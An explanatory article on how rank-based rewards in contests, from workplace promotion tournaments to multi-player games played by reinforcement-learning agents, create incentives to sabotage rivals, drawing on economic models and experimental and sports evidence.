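# Rank and placement rewards in many-player competition, and the incentive to damage rivals

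## What changes when agents are rewarded for rank instead of score?

A rank reward, or placement reward, depends only on the place in which a competitor finishes. Races, promotion contests and most board games work this way. The winner of a race gets the same medal whether the margin was a second or a minute. A competitor can therefore move up either by doing better or by making somebody ahead of it do worse. Economists have written about the second method since the 1980s, often in the context of workers competing for promotion, and researchers who train programs to play games with several players now face it too.

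In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economics literature, Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) give an example from Microsoft. Under chief executive Steve Ballmer, the company reviewed employees relative to each other. Top performers got bonuses and promotions, and people at the bottom often feared for their jobs. One engineer reported that colleagues openly sabotaged each other's work. Employees also quietly withheld information that might have helped a colleague get ahead.

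### Learning agents and free-for-all games

Many of these agents are programs trained by reinforcement learning. Such a program acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. So if the reward depends on something the designer did not have in mind, such as a rival's bad luck, training will favour that too.

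A free-for-all is a contest of three or more players without fixed teams. Examples include four-player mahjong and the deathmatch mode of shooting games, where the player with the most eliminations wins. In a battle royale, players eliminate each other until one is left. Battle royale video games start dozens or hundreds of players on a large map with almost no equipment, then shrink the safe area so that the survivors cannot keep avoiding each other. A player can get quite far by hiding while the others fight.

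### The reward rules and a worked example

A designer can turn the result of a contest into reward in several ways. A score reward equals the player's own score. A relative-score reward is the player's own score minus the average score of the others. The other common rules are rank rewards. Winner-take-all rewards only first place. Graded places give a reward that decreases from first place to last. A last-place penalty gives every player the same reward except the one who finishes last, as in a round of musical chairs.

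Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, have scores of 10, 9, 6 and 3. B can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of another agent's points. If B attacks A, A falls to 7 and B to 8, so B moves from second place to first. If B attacks C, C falls to 3 and B to 8, so B stays second. The table shows what B receives under each rule, with a prize of 1 for winner-take-all, a graded scale of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a penalty of 1 for coming last.

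| Reward rule | No attack | B attacks A | B attacks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Relative score | 2⅔ | 2⅔ | 2⅔ |
| Winner-take-all | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Graded places | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Last-place penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score reward never favors either attack, since B loses a point each time. It rewards harming a rival only when the harm brings the attacker points, as in a deathmatch, where eliminations are the score. The same would be true here if B could steal C's points instead of destroying them.

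Winner-take-all and graded places reward B for attacking A but not for any other attack. B could have given up anything less than 2 points to make that attack and still finished ahead of A. Under a rank reward, losing points does not reduce B's reward unless it changes B's place.

Under the last-place penalty, no agent in this line-up has a reason to attack. B is safe in second. D is last and needs to escape, but attacking C would leave D at 2 and C at 3, so D would still be last. If D had started on 5, the same attack would have worked, leaving D at 4 and C at 3. This rule therefore moves the incentive to attack to the bottom of the field.

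The attack leaves B's relative score unchanged, because destroying 3 points anywhere among B's three rivals lowers their average by 1, and B also loses 1 point by attacking. This exact balance is a coincidence of the numbers. If B lost slightly less by attacking, its relative score would rise, and by the same amount whether it attacked A or D.

In the example, attacking lowers B's own score. Often an attack instead takes effort or money, or risks punishment. *Ranking Games that have Competitiveness-based Strategies* (Goldberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) studies contests in which a player's payoff is the prize for its place minus the cost of its action. The actions in the paper are levels of effort, but the same formula applies to an attack. B then attacks A only if the prize gap, here the difference in reward between first and second place, is larger than the cost of attacking. Tournament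 theory, the economists' account of contests for promotion, starts from this comparison.

Real graded scales can be very uneven. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes a program of the same name trained to play four-player Japanese mahjong, where the final reward depends on how the players rank by total points after about 8 to 12 rounds. The program played on Tenhou, an online platform with its own ranking points. In the room open to AI programs, a 10 dan player gains 50 points for first place and 20 for second, gets nothing for third, and loses 180 for fourth, so avoiding last place matters most. Suphx came fourth in 18.7% of its games, against 20.5% for top human players. The difference in first places was smaller, 29.3% against 28.0%.

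The scale also leads to moves that are not attacks and would be hard to explain under a score reward. In the last round, Suphx declines to declare a winning hand if doing so would still leave it last overall. Li and colleagues note that a human player with a big lead may deliberately let the third- or fourth-placed player win a late round to keep first place safe. *Mahjax* (Nishimori, Okano and colleagues, 2026) presents newer training software for the same game and lists "rank defense and temporary cooperation" among the things a full-length game requires. It measures agents by average place, where 2.5 is the expected result for four equal players.

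Changing only the reward can change a learned policy a good deal. In *CoupVisor*, Huynh (2026) trained the same kind of network with two different rewards on the same recorded games of Coup, a bluffing card game in which players eliminate each other. The first reward was for coins gained and cards kept, and the second was for choosing the move that the eventual winner of the recorded game had made. With the first reward, the program did much worse than one that imitated recorded play, and with the second it beat every player in the comparison. The second reward is an indirect stand-in for winning, because it is given for playing like winners. The comparison also measured only strength of play, not how much either program harmed its rivals.

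### Ranking games and zero-sum games

*Ranking Games* (Brandt, Fischer and colleagues, 2008) defines a ranking game as one in which every outcome is an ordering of the players from first to last. Each player likes a higher place at least as much as a lower one, strictly prefers first place to last, and does not care how the other players are ordered. With *n* players, each player's preferences can therefore be written as a list of *n* numbers, one for each place, that starts at 1 for first, never rises, and ends at 0 for last. Winner-take-all is the list (1, 0, ..., 0), which Brandt and colleagues call a single-winner game. The last-place penalty is (1, ..., 1, 0), which they call a single-loser game.

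A game is zero-sum if the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so that one player's gain is a loss to others. (The total need not be zero, since subtracting a constant from the rewards would make it zero.) Every two-player ranking game is zero-sum, because one player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Anything that raises one player's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Harming the opponent is therefore equivalent to helping oneself, even in a contest where both players could have scored more by leaving each other alone.

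With three or more players, the total reward is still fixed if everyone gets the same reward for a given place and nothing is deducted. In the four-agent example with graded places, the rewards always add up to 6. But the interests of any two agents need not be opposed. If A fell from first place to last, A would lose 3 and the other three would gain 1 each, so B and C would both benefit. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that no change in such a game can benefit everyone, but a smaller group of players can gain together at the expense of the rest.

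This is why competition among three or more players can involve alliances and kingmakers, players who cannot win but can decide who does. In the example, C is a kingmaker because it cannot reach first place with a single attack but can put B there by attacking A.

Two-player zero-sum games are also convenient for training because a player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does, so in principle it need not adapt to its opponent. Hughes and colleagues argue that research built around such games may miss the social abilities that other settings demand. For example, an agent rewarded for rank never has to choose which rival to attack when it has only one opponent.

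Rewards for rank also may not add up to a fixed total when players value the ranks differently. Brandt and colleagues give an example with three players in which the first two care only about winning and the third cares only about not coming last. If the third player finishes last, the rewards add up to 1. If the first player wins and the third comes second, they add up to 2. The same thing happens in practice on Tenhou, where a 4 dan player loses 90 ranking points for finishing fourth and a 10 dan player loses 180. The two can meet at the same table, so the total depends on which of them comes last.

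The total is also no longer fixed once effort or spending is subtracted from the prizes. Goldberg and colleagues observe that all the prizes go out however well or badly the players perform, so the players as a group would do best if everyone made the least possible effort. Likewise, if B spends money on its attack, the prizes still add up to 6, and the four agents together are worse off by the amount B spent.

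Rank rewards and relative-score rewards are both zero-sum with any number of players, so that property alone does not determine which rivals are worth attacking. Under relative-score rewards, a point of damage is worth the same to the attacker whichever rival suffers it, while under rank rewards it is worth nothing unless it changes the attacker's place.

### Who is harmed, and what counts as sabotage or spite

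When B attacks A, A is the target and the other contestants, C and D, are bystanders. An outsider is someone the contest affects but does not rank, such as a customer of the contestants' employer.

Bystanders can gain from an attack. If B attacks C, then C drops to 3 points and ties with D. Under Goldberg and colleagues' rule, tied players share the prizes for their places, so D's graded reward rises from 0 to ½ without D doing anything. A simple attack like B's cannot lower a bystander's rank, because it reduces only the attacker's and target's scores. Bystanders suffer when an attack also damages them, for instance if B can hurt A only by destroying something that C and D also use. A rank reward gives B no reason to avoid this, as long as B's own place is secure.

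A game can be zero-sum among its players and still do a lot of damage to other people, because the sum includes only the players' rewards. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a survey of spectators at the judo world championship, who enjoyed the matches less when there were more fouls. They also discuss innovation races between firms, where sabotaging a rival's research may deprive the public of part of the invention's benefit.

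Sabotage here means a costly act that lowers a rival's performance, done to improve one's own place. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish it from cheating that only improves the cheat's own performance, such as doping, and from punishment, which is usually a response to a broken norm and often brings the punisher no material benefit. These categories can overlap, as when a boxer cheats and commits sabotage by putting an irritant on his gloves.

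Sabotage also requires a way to affect the rival, and a rank reward can exist without one. Some recent methods for training language models use rank rewards. *ArenaRL* (2026) describes a method that compares a group of attempts by the same model in a tournament. In the round-robin version, each attempt's score is the share of the others that it beats. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) describes another method, which ranks candidate solvers on each problem and gives the winner extra weight. It uses ranks because they remove arbitrary differences in scale between problems. Both methods compare separate attempts, and an attempt that cannot interfere with the others can move up only by being better.

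Spite is wanting another's loss for its own sake. It can lead to the same act as sabotage, so an observer can't tell from B's attack on A which of the two motivated it. An attack on D is more informative because it cannot improve B's place. A B that cared only about rank would have no reason to sacrifice anything for it, though a spiteful B might. A relative-score reward complicates this test, because it gives B a third of a point for every point that any rival loses. An agent trained on relative score may therefore attack D only to increase its own reward, and an observer who did not know the reward could easily mistake that for spite. Brandt and colleagues use "spitefulness" to mean maximising one's payoff relative to everyone else's, and they call ranking games only "remotely related" to it.

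## Why do rank-order tournaments pay people to sabotage one another?

Tournament theory began as an explanation of why an employer might pay by rank. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, started from the difficulty of measuring work. Employers can pay for effort if they can easily observe it. Otherwise, a fixed wage gives workers a reason to shirk, so employers do better to pay for output, usually with a piece rate, a fixed sum for each unit produced. But some output is hard to measure too. A manager's contribution to a company's profit, for example, is harder to measure than a salesperson's sales. It is often easier to tell which of two managers did better than to say how much each produced.

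Lazear and Rosen used this idea to explain executive pay. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although nobody becomes three times as skilled in a day. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that rewards the winner for years of earlier work and gives everyone who might win it a reason to work hard now.

### Effort, luck and the chance of winning

The basic model has two workers of equal ability. Each chooses how hard to work, and each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. (Lazear and Rosen had whole careers in mind, so in their paper workers choose how much to invest in skill.) A worker's output is effort plus luck. The employer sees the output but cannot tell how much of it was luck. Whoever produces more gets the winner's prize, W₁, and the other gets the loser's prize, W₂, whatever the margin.

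Write *e* for a worker's own effort and *E* for the opponent's. If the worker wins with probability *P* and effort costs C(*e*), the expected payoff is

*P* × W₁ + (1 − *P*) × W₂ − C(*e*)

The worker wins if *e* − *E* is larger than the opponent's luck minus the worker's own. So *P* = G(*e* − *E*), where G(*x*) is the probability that the difference in luck is below *x*. A little more effort raises this probability at the rate g(*e* − *E*), where g is the density of the difference in luck, a measure of how likely each size of difference is. The worker keeps adding effort until the gain in expected prize money equals the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of effort:

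(W₁ − W₂) × g(*e* − *E*) = C′(*e*)

Since the two workers are alike, they choose the same effort, and the condition becomes

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(*e*)

Here g(0) reflects how often luck leaves two equal workers so close that a little more effort decides the contest. Effort depends only on this number, the prize gap, and the cost of effort. Adding the same amount to both prizes does not change effort, though it may persuade more people to enter. Both workers work hard, their efforts cancel out, and each wins half the time, but a worker who eased off would win less often.

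A tournament can still produce the efficient amount of effort. If a unit of output is worth V, effort is efficient when one more unit of it would cost the worker exactly V. A piece rate of V per unit leads workers to that level, and so does a prize gap of V/g(0). Lazear and Rosen show that competition between employers pushes the gap to this value. If a firm set a larger gap, its workers would work too hard, and another firm could hire them away with a smaller one because the reduction in effort would be worth more to them than the expected pay they lost. Risk-neutral workers, who care only about their average payoff, are equally well off under a piece rate or a tournament. The result extends to any number of contestants.

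The more luck there is, the smaller g(0) becomes, because a large difference in luck usually outweighs a small difference in effort. The employer then needs a larger prize gap to get the same effort. With too little luck, a slight increase in effort would almost guarantee a win, and there may be no pair of effort levels that neither worker would want to change.

### Adding sabotage to the model

In this model, a worker can affect only their own output. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, the first economists to allow for destructive behavior in contests were Dye in 1984 and Lazear, who co-developed the original model, in 1989.

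Let the worker destroy *s* units of the opponent's output, while the opponent destroys *S* units of the worker's. Before luck, the worker produces *e* − *S* and the opponent produces *E* − *s*. The worker's lead is therefore

(*e* − *S*) − (*E* − *s*) = (*e* + *s*) − (*E* + *S*)

and the chance of winning is G(*e* + *s* − *E* − *S*). Effort and sabotage enter this formula in the same way, so with two players a unit of harm raises the chance of winning exactly as much as a unit of effort. Only their costs differ. The worker increases each of them until its marginal cost equals (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

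For example, suppose each worker's luck is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, which makes g(0) equal to 1. The prize gap is 0.5, effort costs *e*²/2, and sabotage costs 2*s*². Setting the marginal costs, *e* for effort and 4*s* for sabotage, each equal to 0.5 gives effort of 0.5 and sabotage of 0.125. Leaving luck aside, sabotage reduces each worker's net output from 0.5 to 0.375, and each still wins half the time.

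The sabotage gains neither worker anything and costs each about 0.031. Both would be better off if they could agree to stop. But a worker who stopped alone, while still working at 0.5, would win only about 38% of the time, losing about 0.059 in expected prize money to save 0.031.

In this example, the marginal cost of sabotage is four times that of an equal amount of effort, and the workers do a quarter as much sabotage as effort. They still do some because the marginal cost of the first small act is almost zero. This depends on the shape of the cost curve. If even minor sabotage carried a risk of dismissal, or troubled the worker's conscience, that might be enough to prevent it.

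A piece rate is a score reward, so a worker earns nothing by destroying another worker's output. The equivalence Lazear and Rosen found between pay by rank and pay by output therefore no longer holds once workers can harm each other.

### Lazear's remedy and its price

In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) argued that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, narrowing pay differences reduces uncooperative behavior that hurts the firm, and that some narrowing is efficient. Personnel managers often say that more equal pay reduces disharmony among workers, but Lazear thought this was far from obvious because the better workers may resent it.

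The two-worker example shows why. Effort and sabotage both depend on the prize gap multiplied by g(0), so a smaller gap reduces both. The table assumes that a unit of output is worth 0.5, which would make 0.5 the efficient gap if sabotage were impossible. The surplus is the value of a worker's net output minus the cost of that worker's effort and sabotage. (Luck adds the same average amount to output in every row, so the table omits it.)

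| Prize gap | Effort | Sabotage | Net output | Surplus per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, sabotage impossible | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.5, sabotage possible | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.031 |
| 0.3, sabotage possible | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.056 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When sabotage is possible, a gap of 0.3 gives the largest surplus, but this is still less than half the 0.125 that a piece rate would give with or without the opportunity for sabotage. Net output is lower than with a gap of 0.5. The surplus is higher only because the workers' costs are lower, so an employer who cared only about output would keep the gap at 0.5.

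Chowdhury and Gürtler report that Drago and Turnbull (1991) went further than Lazear and proposed not running tournaments where sabotage is a serious threat. Lazear and Rosen's original paper notes that a bonus for beating a fixed standard can motivate workers as effectively as a bonus for beating an opponent. They did not propose this as a cure for sabotage, but workers gain nothing by harming one another under a fixed standard. However, the employer must then measure output against the standard, and avoiding such measurement was the reason to pay by rank.

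Making the contest more random does not help either. More luck reduces the returns to sabotage and effort by the same proportion, so an employer who widens the prize gap to restore effort also restores sabotage. To reduce sabotage without losing effort, the employer has to make sabotage less attractive relative to effort, for instance by monitoring and punishing it.

### Evidence on the size of the prize gap

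People who sabotage colleagues usually hide it, so there is little direct evidence from workplaces. Drago and Garvey surveyed Australian workers in the 1990s and found that colleagues helped each other less where promotion incentives were strong. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, point out that answers to such sensitive questions may reflect other things, such as company culture. They instead ran a laboratory experiment in which they could observe every act of sabotage.

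In one experiment, students played 30 rounds in groups of one employer and three workers. In each round the employer could offer a prize gap of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 points. Each worker then chose a level of effort and a level of sabotage, and higher levels of either cost more. Luck added or removed up to 60 units of output, and the worker with the highest output won. Each unit of sabotage took one unit of output from each rival, so it improved the saboteur's chances as much as a unit of effort did. In the main version, the instructions did not use the word "sabotage", and workers simply chose two numbers.

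Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize gap, but by less than the model predicts. For each extra point in the gap, effort rose by 0.110 units and sabotage by 0.041, compared with predictions of 0.292 and 0.083. Because each unit of sabotage harmed two people, the extra sabotage cancelled out most of the extra effort. Output per worker rose by only 0.03 units per point, compared with a prediction of 0.125.

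The employers chose the prize gaps themselves, so the workers may have been reacting partly to what they thought of the employer. When the employer offered more total prize money but kept the gap the same, effort rose by about 9 units and sabotage did not change. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest, plausibly, that workers returned the employer's generosity by working harder because this also helped them win, whereas sabotaging less would have made them less likely to win.

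In a second version of the experiment, the instructions described an employment relationship and used the word "sabotage". Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1 units, but most of the effect was in rounds with flat pay. When there was a prize to win, sabotage fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which was not statistically significant. In a third version, the whole group could exchange messages, and average sabotage was 4.4. These groups often settled on flat pay, which the employer chose 60% of the time, compared with 29% in the main version, and usually at the higher of the two flat wages on offer. In the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect, messages no longer made a clear difference to sabotage.

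The employers seem to have understood that tournaments encourage sabotage. They chose a tournament in 59% of rounds in the main version, and in about 85% when Harbring and Irlenbusch made sabotage impossible. Harbring and Irlenbusch also describe a two-worker experiment in which Falk, Fehr and Huffman found that employers chose smaller prize gaps when the workers could sabotage each other.

Spanish football provides evidence from outside the laboratory on the effects of larger prizes. In another paper called *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005) studied a rule change that raised the reward for winning a league match from two points to three, to encourage attacking play. A draw still earned one point, so the difference between winning and drawing doubled. They compared the teams' behavior in the league with their behavior in a competition whose incentives had not changed,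 which helps to rule out a general trend toward rougher football.

Teams put more effort into attacking, but they also did substantially more to stop their opponents, and the number of goals did not change. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that teams started matches with more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and committed more fouls. Del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010) studied the same rule change and found that teams that were ahead became more likely to have a player sent off. Fouls and red cards are reasonable signs of sabotage. Choosing more defenders is weaker evidence, because defending is part of normal play and counts as sabotage only in the economists' broad sense.

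### Evidence on the cost of sabotage

*Sabotage in tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) studied a rule change in judo that reduced the penalty for sabotage but left the prize the same. Referees give a penalty called a shido for minor breaches of the rules, many of which hinder an opponent's attack, such as bending back a finger to break a grip or kicking an arm away. Before 2009, a fighter's first shido gave the opponent the lowest type of score. The International Judo Federation then abolished that score, so the first shido became a warning that gave the opponent no score. The scores for a second, third or fourth shido did not change.

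Balafoutas and colleagues compared all 1,422 fights at the 2007 and 2009 world championships. The share of fighters who received no shido fell from 66.3% to 42.3%, and the average number per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99. The first shido also came earlier, after an average of 107 seconds instead of 139. The number of shidos had been falling between 2003 and 2007, so the increase did not continue an existing trend. By 2009, penalties decided 17.3% of fights, up from 10.6%.

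The share of fighters with two or more shidos tripled, from 10% to about 30%, although the consequences of a second shido were no lighter than before. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that because the first shido no longer affected the score, fighters used it at the first sign of trouble, which left more time in which they might need another. Referees may also have given the first shido more readily for the same reason. The data record penalties, so they cannot separate a change in refereeing from a change in fighting.

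### How the threat of sabotage affects effort

In the two-worker example, sabotage destroys output but leaves effort at 0.5. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, found that effort can fall too. They gave 160 students, in sessions of eight, half an hour to print letters, put them into envelopes and address the envelopes by hand. The students then counted each other's envelopes and rated their quality. A postal worker also counted and rated them to provide an independent measure.

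Under the piece rate, a student earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournament, the best producer received an extra $25, and only the experimenter's assessment counted. In a third version, both the ordinary pay and the bonus depended on the average of the assessments made by the experimenter and the student's seven rivals. A student who cared only about winning the bonus should have reported that everyone else had produced nothing.

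The bonus by itself raised average production from 13.7 envelopes to 14.8. When the rivals' reports counted, production fell to 12.3, which was lower than under the piece rate. The students also gave each other too little credit, reporting an average of 7.6 envelopes per rival after adjusting for quality, while the postal worker's figure was 9.6. Only nine of the roughly 280 reports in this version gave a rival a count of zero. Most of the dishonesty was less obvious, and students could hide it in their ratings of quality.

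Carpenter and colleagues attribute the lost production to what students expected of each other. In the version with rivals' reports, 60% said they had expected an accurate count, compared with 89% across the whole experiment. Students who expected accuracy produced more, and after the analysis accounted for this expectation, output in that version was no longer lower. However, the students answered after finishing the work, so some may have been explaining a poor performance.

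The difference from the two-worker example probably arose because students in the experiment who produced more lost more to their rivals' reports. A student who made four more envelopes than a rival could expect that rival to acknowledge a lead of about three, so extra work earned less credit. In the example, the opponent removes a fixed amount of output, so an extra unit of effort is worth as much as it would be without sabotage. The under-reporting in the experiment also cost the saboteur no money, and it reduced the rival's recorded output without destroying any envelopes.

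### Sabotage without a prize gap

If workers cared only about money, a prize gap of zero would end sabotage. In the main version of Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, workers on flat pay still chose an average of 5.7 units of sabotage, about half the average with a prize. The same people played together for 30 rounds, so some of the sabotage may have been retaliation for earlier rounds.

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, made retaliation harder and removed money as a motive. They formed new groups of three every round and did not reveal who had sabotaged whom. Everyone received the same pay, equivalent to one euro a round, for a dull task of decoding numbers into letters. Participants did not have to work, and the experimenters provided magazines. In some versions, participants saw their rank within the group after each round. In one of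 these, they could also pay five cents per unit to lower the others' scores. This could lower the target's rank but did not change the target's pay.

Showing people their rank raised average performance from 23.2 correct answers to 28.8. When people could also sabotage one another, the average was 25.5 correct answers, and sabotage lowered the average final score to 25.1. Most of the loss therefore came from people working less, and sabotage itself removed only about 0.4 answers per person. Even participants who never sabotaged anyone and had not been targeted in that round performed worse than those who saw their rank but could not sabotage anyone. Charness and colleagues think the hostile environment discouraged them.

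Some participants were therefore willing to give up part of their own pay to lower another person's score. Charness and colleagues interpret this as a desire for status, although some of it could have been spite. Either way, the experiment shows a limit to Lazear's remedy, since workers who are all paid the same may still sabotage one another if they can see how they rank.

### Contests with only two sides

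The football matches and judo fights had two sides, as did Falk, Fehr and Huffman's experiment. Harbring and Irlenbusch's contests had three workers, those of Charness and colleagues had three participants, and those of Carpenter and colleagues had eight. The incentive to sabotage does not require many competitors, since it is already at full strength in the two-player model. The field studies cover only two-sided contests, so they cannot show whether rank rewards encourage more harm when there are more competitors.

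The laboratory contests had more competitors, but none of these experiments varied the number of competitors alone. Harbring and Irlenbusch preserved the balance of the two-player model by making each act of sabotage hit both rivals. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, each act hit only one. Another version let participants buy extra points for themselves at the same price, which helped them against both rivals. They bought an average of about 0.85 points a round, roughly twice as many as participants destroyed when they could only sabotage. This difference would be expected if harming a single rival is a less effective way to move up when there are others to beat, but participants may also have found inflating their own scores less objectionable than destroying someone else's work.

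## Does the reward for harming a rival shrink as more players join?

Harming one rival helps a player only against that rival, while effort helps against all of them. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. The paper is about lobbying, where an interest group can promote its own cause or undermine a particular competitor's. Either method can work against a single competitor, but a group with nine competitors still has eight to beat after undermining one.

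Those eight also benefit, although they contributed nothing. In economics, a public good is a benefit that people receive whether or not they contribute to it. People tend to provide too little of it because each would rather leave the effort to someone else. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe sabotage as a public good for everyone except its target.

### Effort and harm with N players

The two-worker tournament model extends to any number of players. Suppose *N* equal players compete for a single prize of 1. Each player's output is effort plus luck, and the highest output wins. Luck is independent across players. Let F(*x*) be the probability that a player's luck is below *x*, and f(*x*) the density of luck at *x*.

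If everyone makes the same effort, the luckiest player wins. A small amount of harm to one rival changes the winner in the attacker's favor only if the attacker would otherwise have finished just behind that rival and ahead of the other *N* − 2 players. When the attacker's luck is *x*, the density of the rival having almost exactly the same luck is f(*x*), and the chance that everyone else has less is F(*x*)ᴺ⁻². Averaging over the attacker's own luck gives the rate at which harm raises the attacker's chance of winning:

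gain from harming one rival = ∫ F(*x*)ᴺ⁻² f(*x*)² d*x*

Effort is worth more than harming one rival because raising one's own output by a unit has the same effect on the ranking as lowering every rival's output by a unit. With *N* − 1 equal rivals, harm to one of them is therefore worth 1/(*N* − 1) as much as the same amount of effort. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, prove a version of this for three contestants who may differ in ability. The gain from effort equals the sum of the gains from sabotaging each rival.

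If luck is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, then f(*x*) is 1, F(*x*) is *x*, and the gain from harming one rival is 1/(*N* − 1). The table shows how each player's chance of winning changes per unit of harm.

| Players | Attacker | Target | Each bystander | All bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | −1 | none | 0 |
| 3 | +1/2 | −1 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| 10 | +1/9 | −1 | +1/9 | +8/9 |

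These rates apply to small amounts of harm. With ten players, destroying 0.01 units of a rival's output reduces that rival's chance of winning from 10% to about 9% and raises the attacker's to about 10.1%. Each of the eight bystanders gains as much as the attacker. The target loses about one percentage point in a contest of any size, which is a tenth of its chance of winning with ten players and a fiftieth with two.

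The gain from effort stays at 1 in this example because luck is uniformly distributed. *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2019) shows that the uniform distribution is the only one for which the number of players never affects how hard each one works. With other distributions, effort can rise or fall as players join. The gain from harming a single rival always falls, because the attacker has to beat more bystanders for the harm to matter, but how fast it falls varies.

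In a Tullock contest, a standard model of lobbying, a player's chance of winning can be their share of total effort. Drugov and Ryvkin show that this contest is equivalent to a tournament with a particular distribution of luck. The gain from a 1% increase in effort is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², so the gain from a 1% cut in one rival's performance is proportional to 1/*N*². Going from two players to ten reduces the gain from harming a rival by a factor of 25, compared with 9 under uniform luck.

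### The threshold under relative-score rewards

Under a relative-score reward, the calculation does not involve luck. Suppose an attack costs the attacker *c* points and destroys *h* points of one rival's score. The attacker's own score falls by *c*, and the average score of the others falls by *h*/(*N* − 1). The attack therefore pays only if

*h* > (*N* − 1) × *c*

The attack has to destroy more than one point for each point the attacker gives up when there are two players, and more than nine when there are ten. In the four-agent example, B gave up 1 point to destroy 3, which is the break-even amount for four players. Biologists have derived a similar condition for the evolution of spite in small populations.

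The same threshold applies under winner-take-all if the players are equal, the attack is small, and attacking reduces the attacker's own output. Giving up *c* units of output then loses the attacker as much as *c* units of effort would gain. Once some players are ahead of others, the winner-take-all threshold changes, while the threshold under relative-score rewards does not depend on the scores or on which rival the attacker chooses.

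### Harm to each rival and total harm

If harming a rival brings a smaller reward, players should do less harm to any one rival. But a larger contest also has more potential saboteurs, each with more rivals to target. Whether total sabotage falls depends on how much harder sabotage becomes as a player targets more rivals.

The earlier two-worker model can be extended to *N* workers, here with a prize gap of 0.1. Destroying *s* units of a rival's output costs 2*s*², and a worker bears this cost separately for each rival. The marginal cost is 4*s* and the marginal gain is 0.1/(*N* − 1), so each worker destroys 0.025/(*N* − 1) units of each rival's output. Across all *N* − 1 rivals, that comes to 0.025 units per worker, however many workers there are. Each worker also loses 0.025 units in total, to one attacker in a pair or to nine in a group of ten.

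The cost may instead depend on the total harm a worker does, for instance because all sabotage takes time from the same working day. If destroying a total of *T* units costs 2*T*², each worker's total does fall as the group grows.

| Players | Harm to each rival, separate costs | Total harm by each worker, separate costs | Total harm by each worker, shared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
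| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.0028 | 0.025 | 0.0028 |

With separate costs, ten workers together destroy five times as much output as two (0.25 units against 0.05). With a shared cost, ten destroy about half as much as two (0.028 against 0.05). Konrad's argument therefore shows that attacking a given rival becomes less rewarding as more players join, but it does not by itself show that players in large contests lose less to sabotage.

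As in the two-worker model, sabotage never quite reaches zero in this example. It does if each unit of harm carries an additional cost of 0.02. The gain per unit is 0.1/(*N* − 1), which falls to 0.02 with six workers, so nobody sabotages anyone in groups of six or more. Chowdhury and Gürtler report a similar result from Amegashie (2012), who modelled sabotage as an increase in a rival's cost of effort and found in numerical simulations that players in large contests did not sabotage at all.

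### Harm that reaches every rival at once

Some attacks harm every rival at once, as when an employee hides information that all the other candidates need. Lowering the output of all *N* − 1 rivals by one unit is worth *N* − 1 times as much as lowering one rival's, which makes it worth as much as a unit of effort. Adding players therefore doesn't make this kind of sabotage less attractive relative to effort.

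An attack that reaches *k* of the *N* − 1 rivals is worth *k*/(*N* − 1) as much as the same amount of effort. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a way to exploit this, which Chen proposed in 2005. A firm can consider outside candidates for a promotion if the internal ones perform poorly. Employees can beat the outside candidates by working harder but cannot sabotage them, so effort becomes more attractive relative to sabotage.

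The first experiment on group size, Harbring and Irlenbusch's *How many winners are good to have?* (2008), used attacks that harmed every rival at once. It tested a model in which neither the number of contestants nor the share who win a prize affects effort or sabotage. Participants sabotaged one another, but tournament size had virtually no effect on their behavior.

This result agrees with the model, but it is not evidence against Konrad's argument, which concerns a player who has to choose a particular rival to sabotage. As Chowdhury and Gürtler point out, sabotage in this experiment reduced the output of all the saboteur's opponents, so no unharmed rival could benefit from it. To test Konrad's prediction, an experiment would have to vary the number of players and let them choose whom to sabotage.

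When every act of sabotage hits all rivals, each player loses more as the group grows, even if individual sabotage stays constant. If everyone chooses the same level, a player is harmed by one saboteur in a pair and by seven in a group of eight. The average choice in such an experiment could therefore stay the same while each participant's losses rise sevenfold.

A later experiment did find less sabotage in larger groups. *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) used a version of Konrad's model in which a player's performance is effort divided by 1 plus all the sabotage the player receives. Each act of sabotage again hits every rival equally, but the model still predicts less sabotage from each player in larger groups, because an extra unit of sabotage does less damage to a rival whom several others are already sabotaging.

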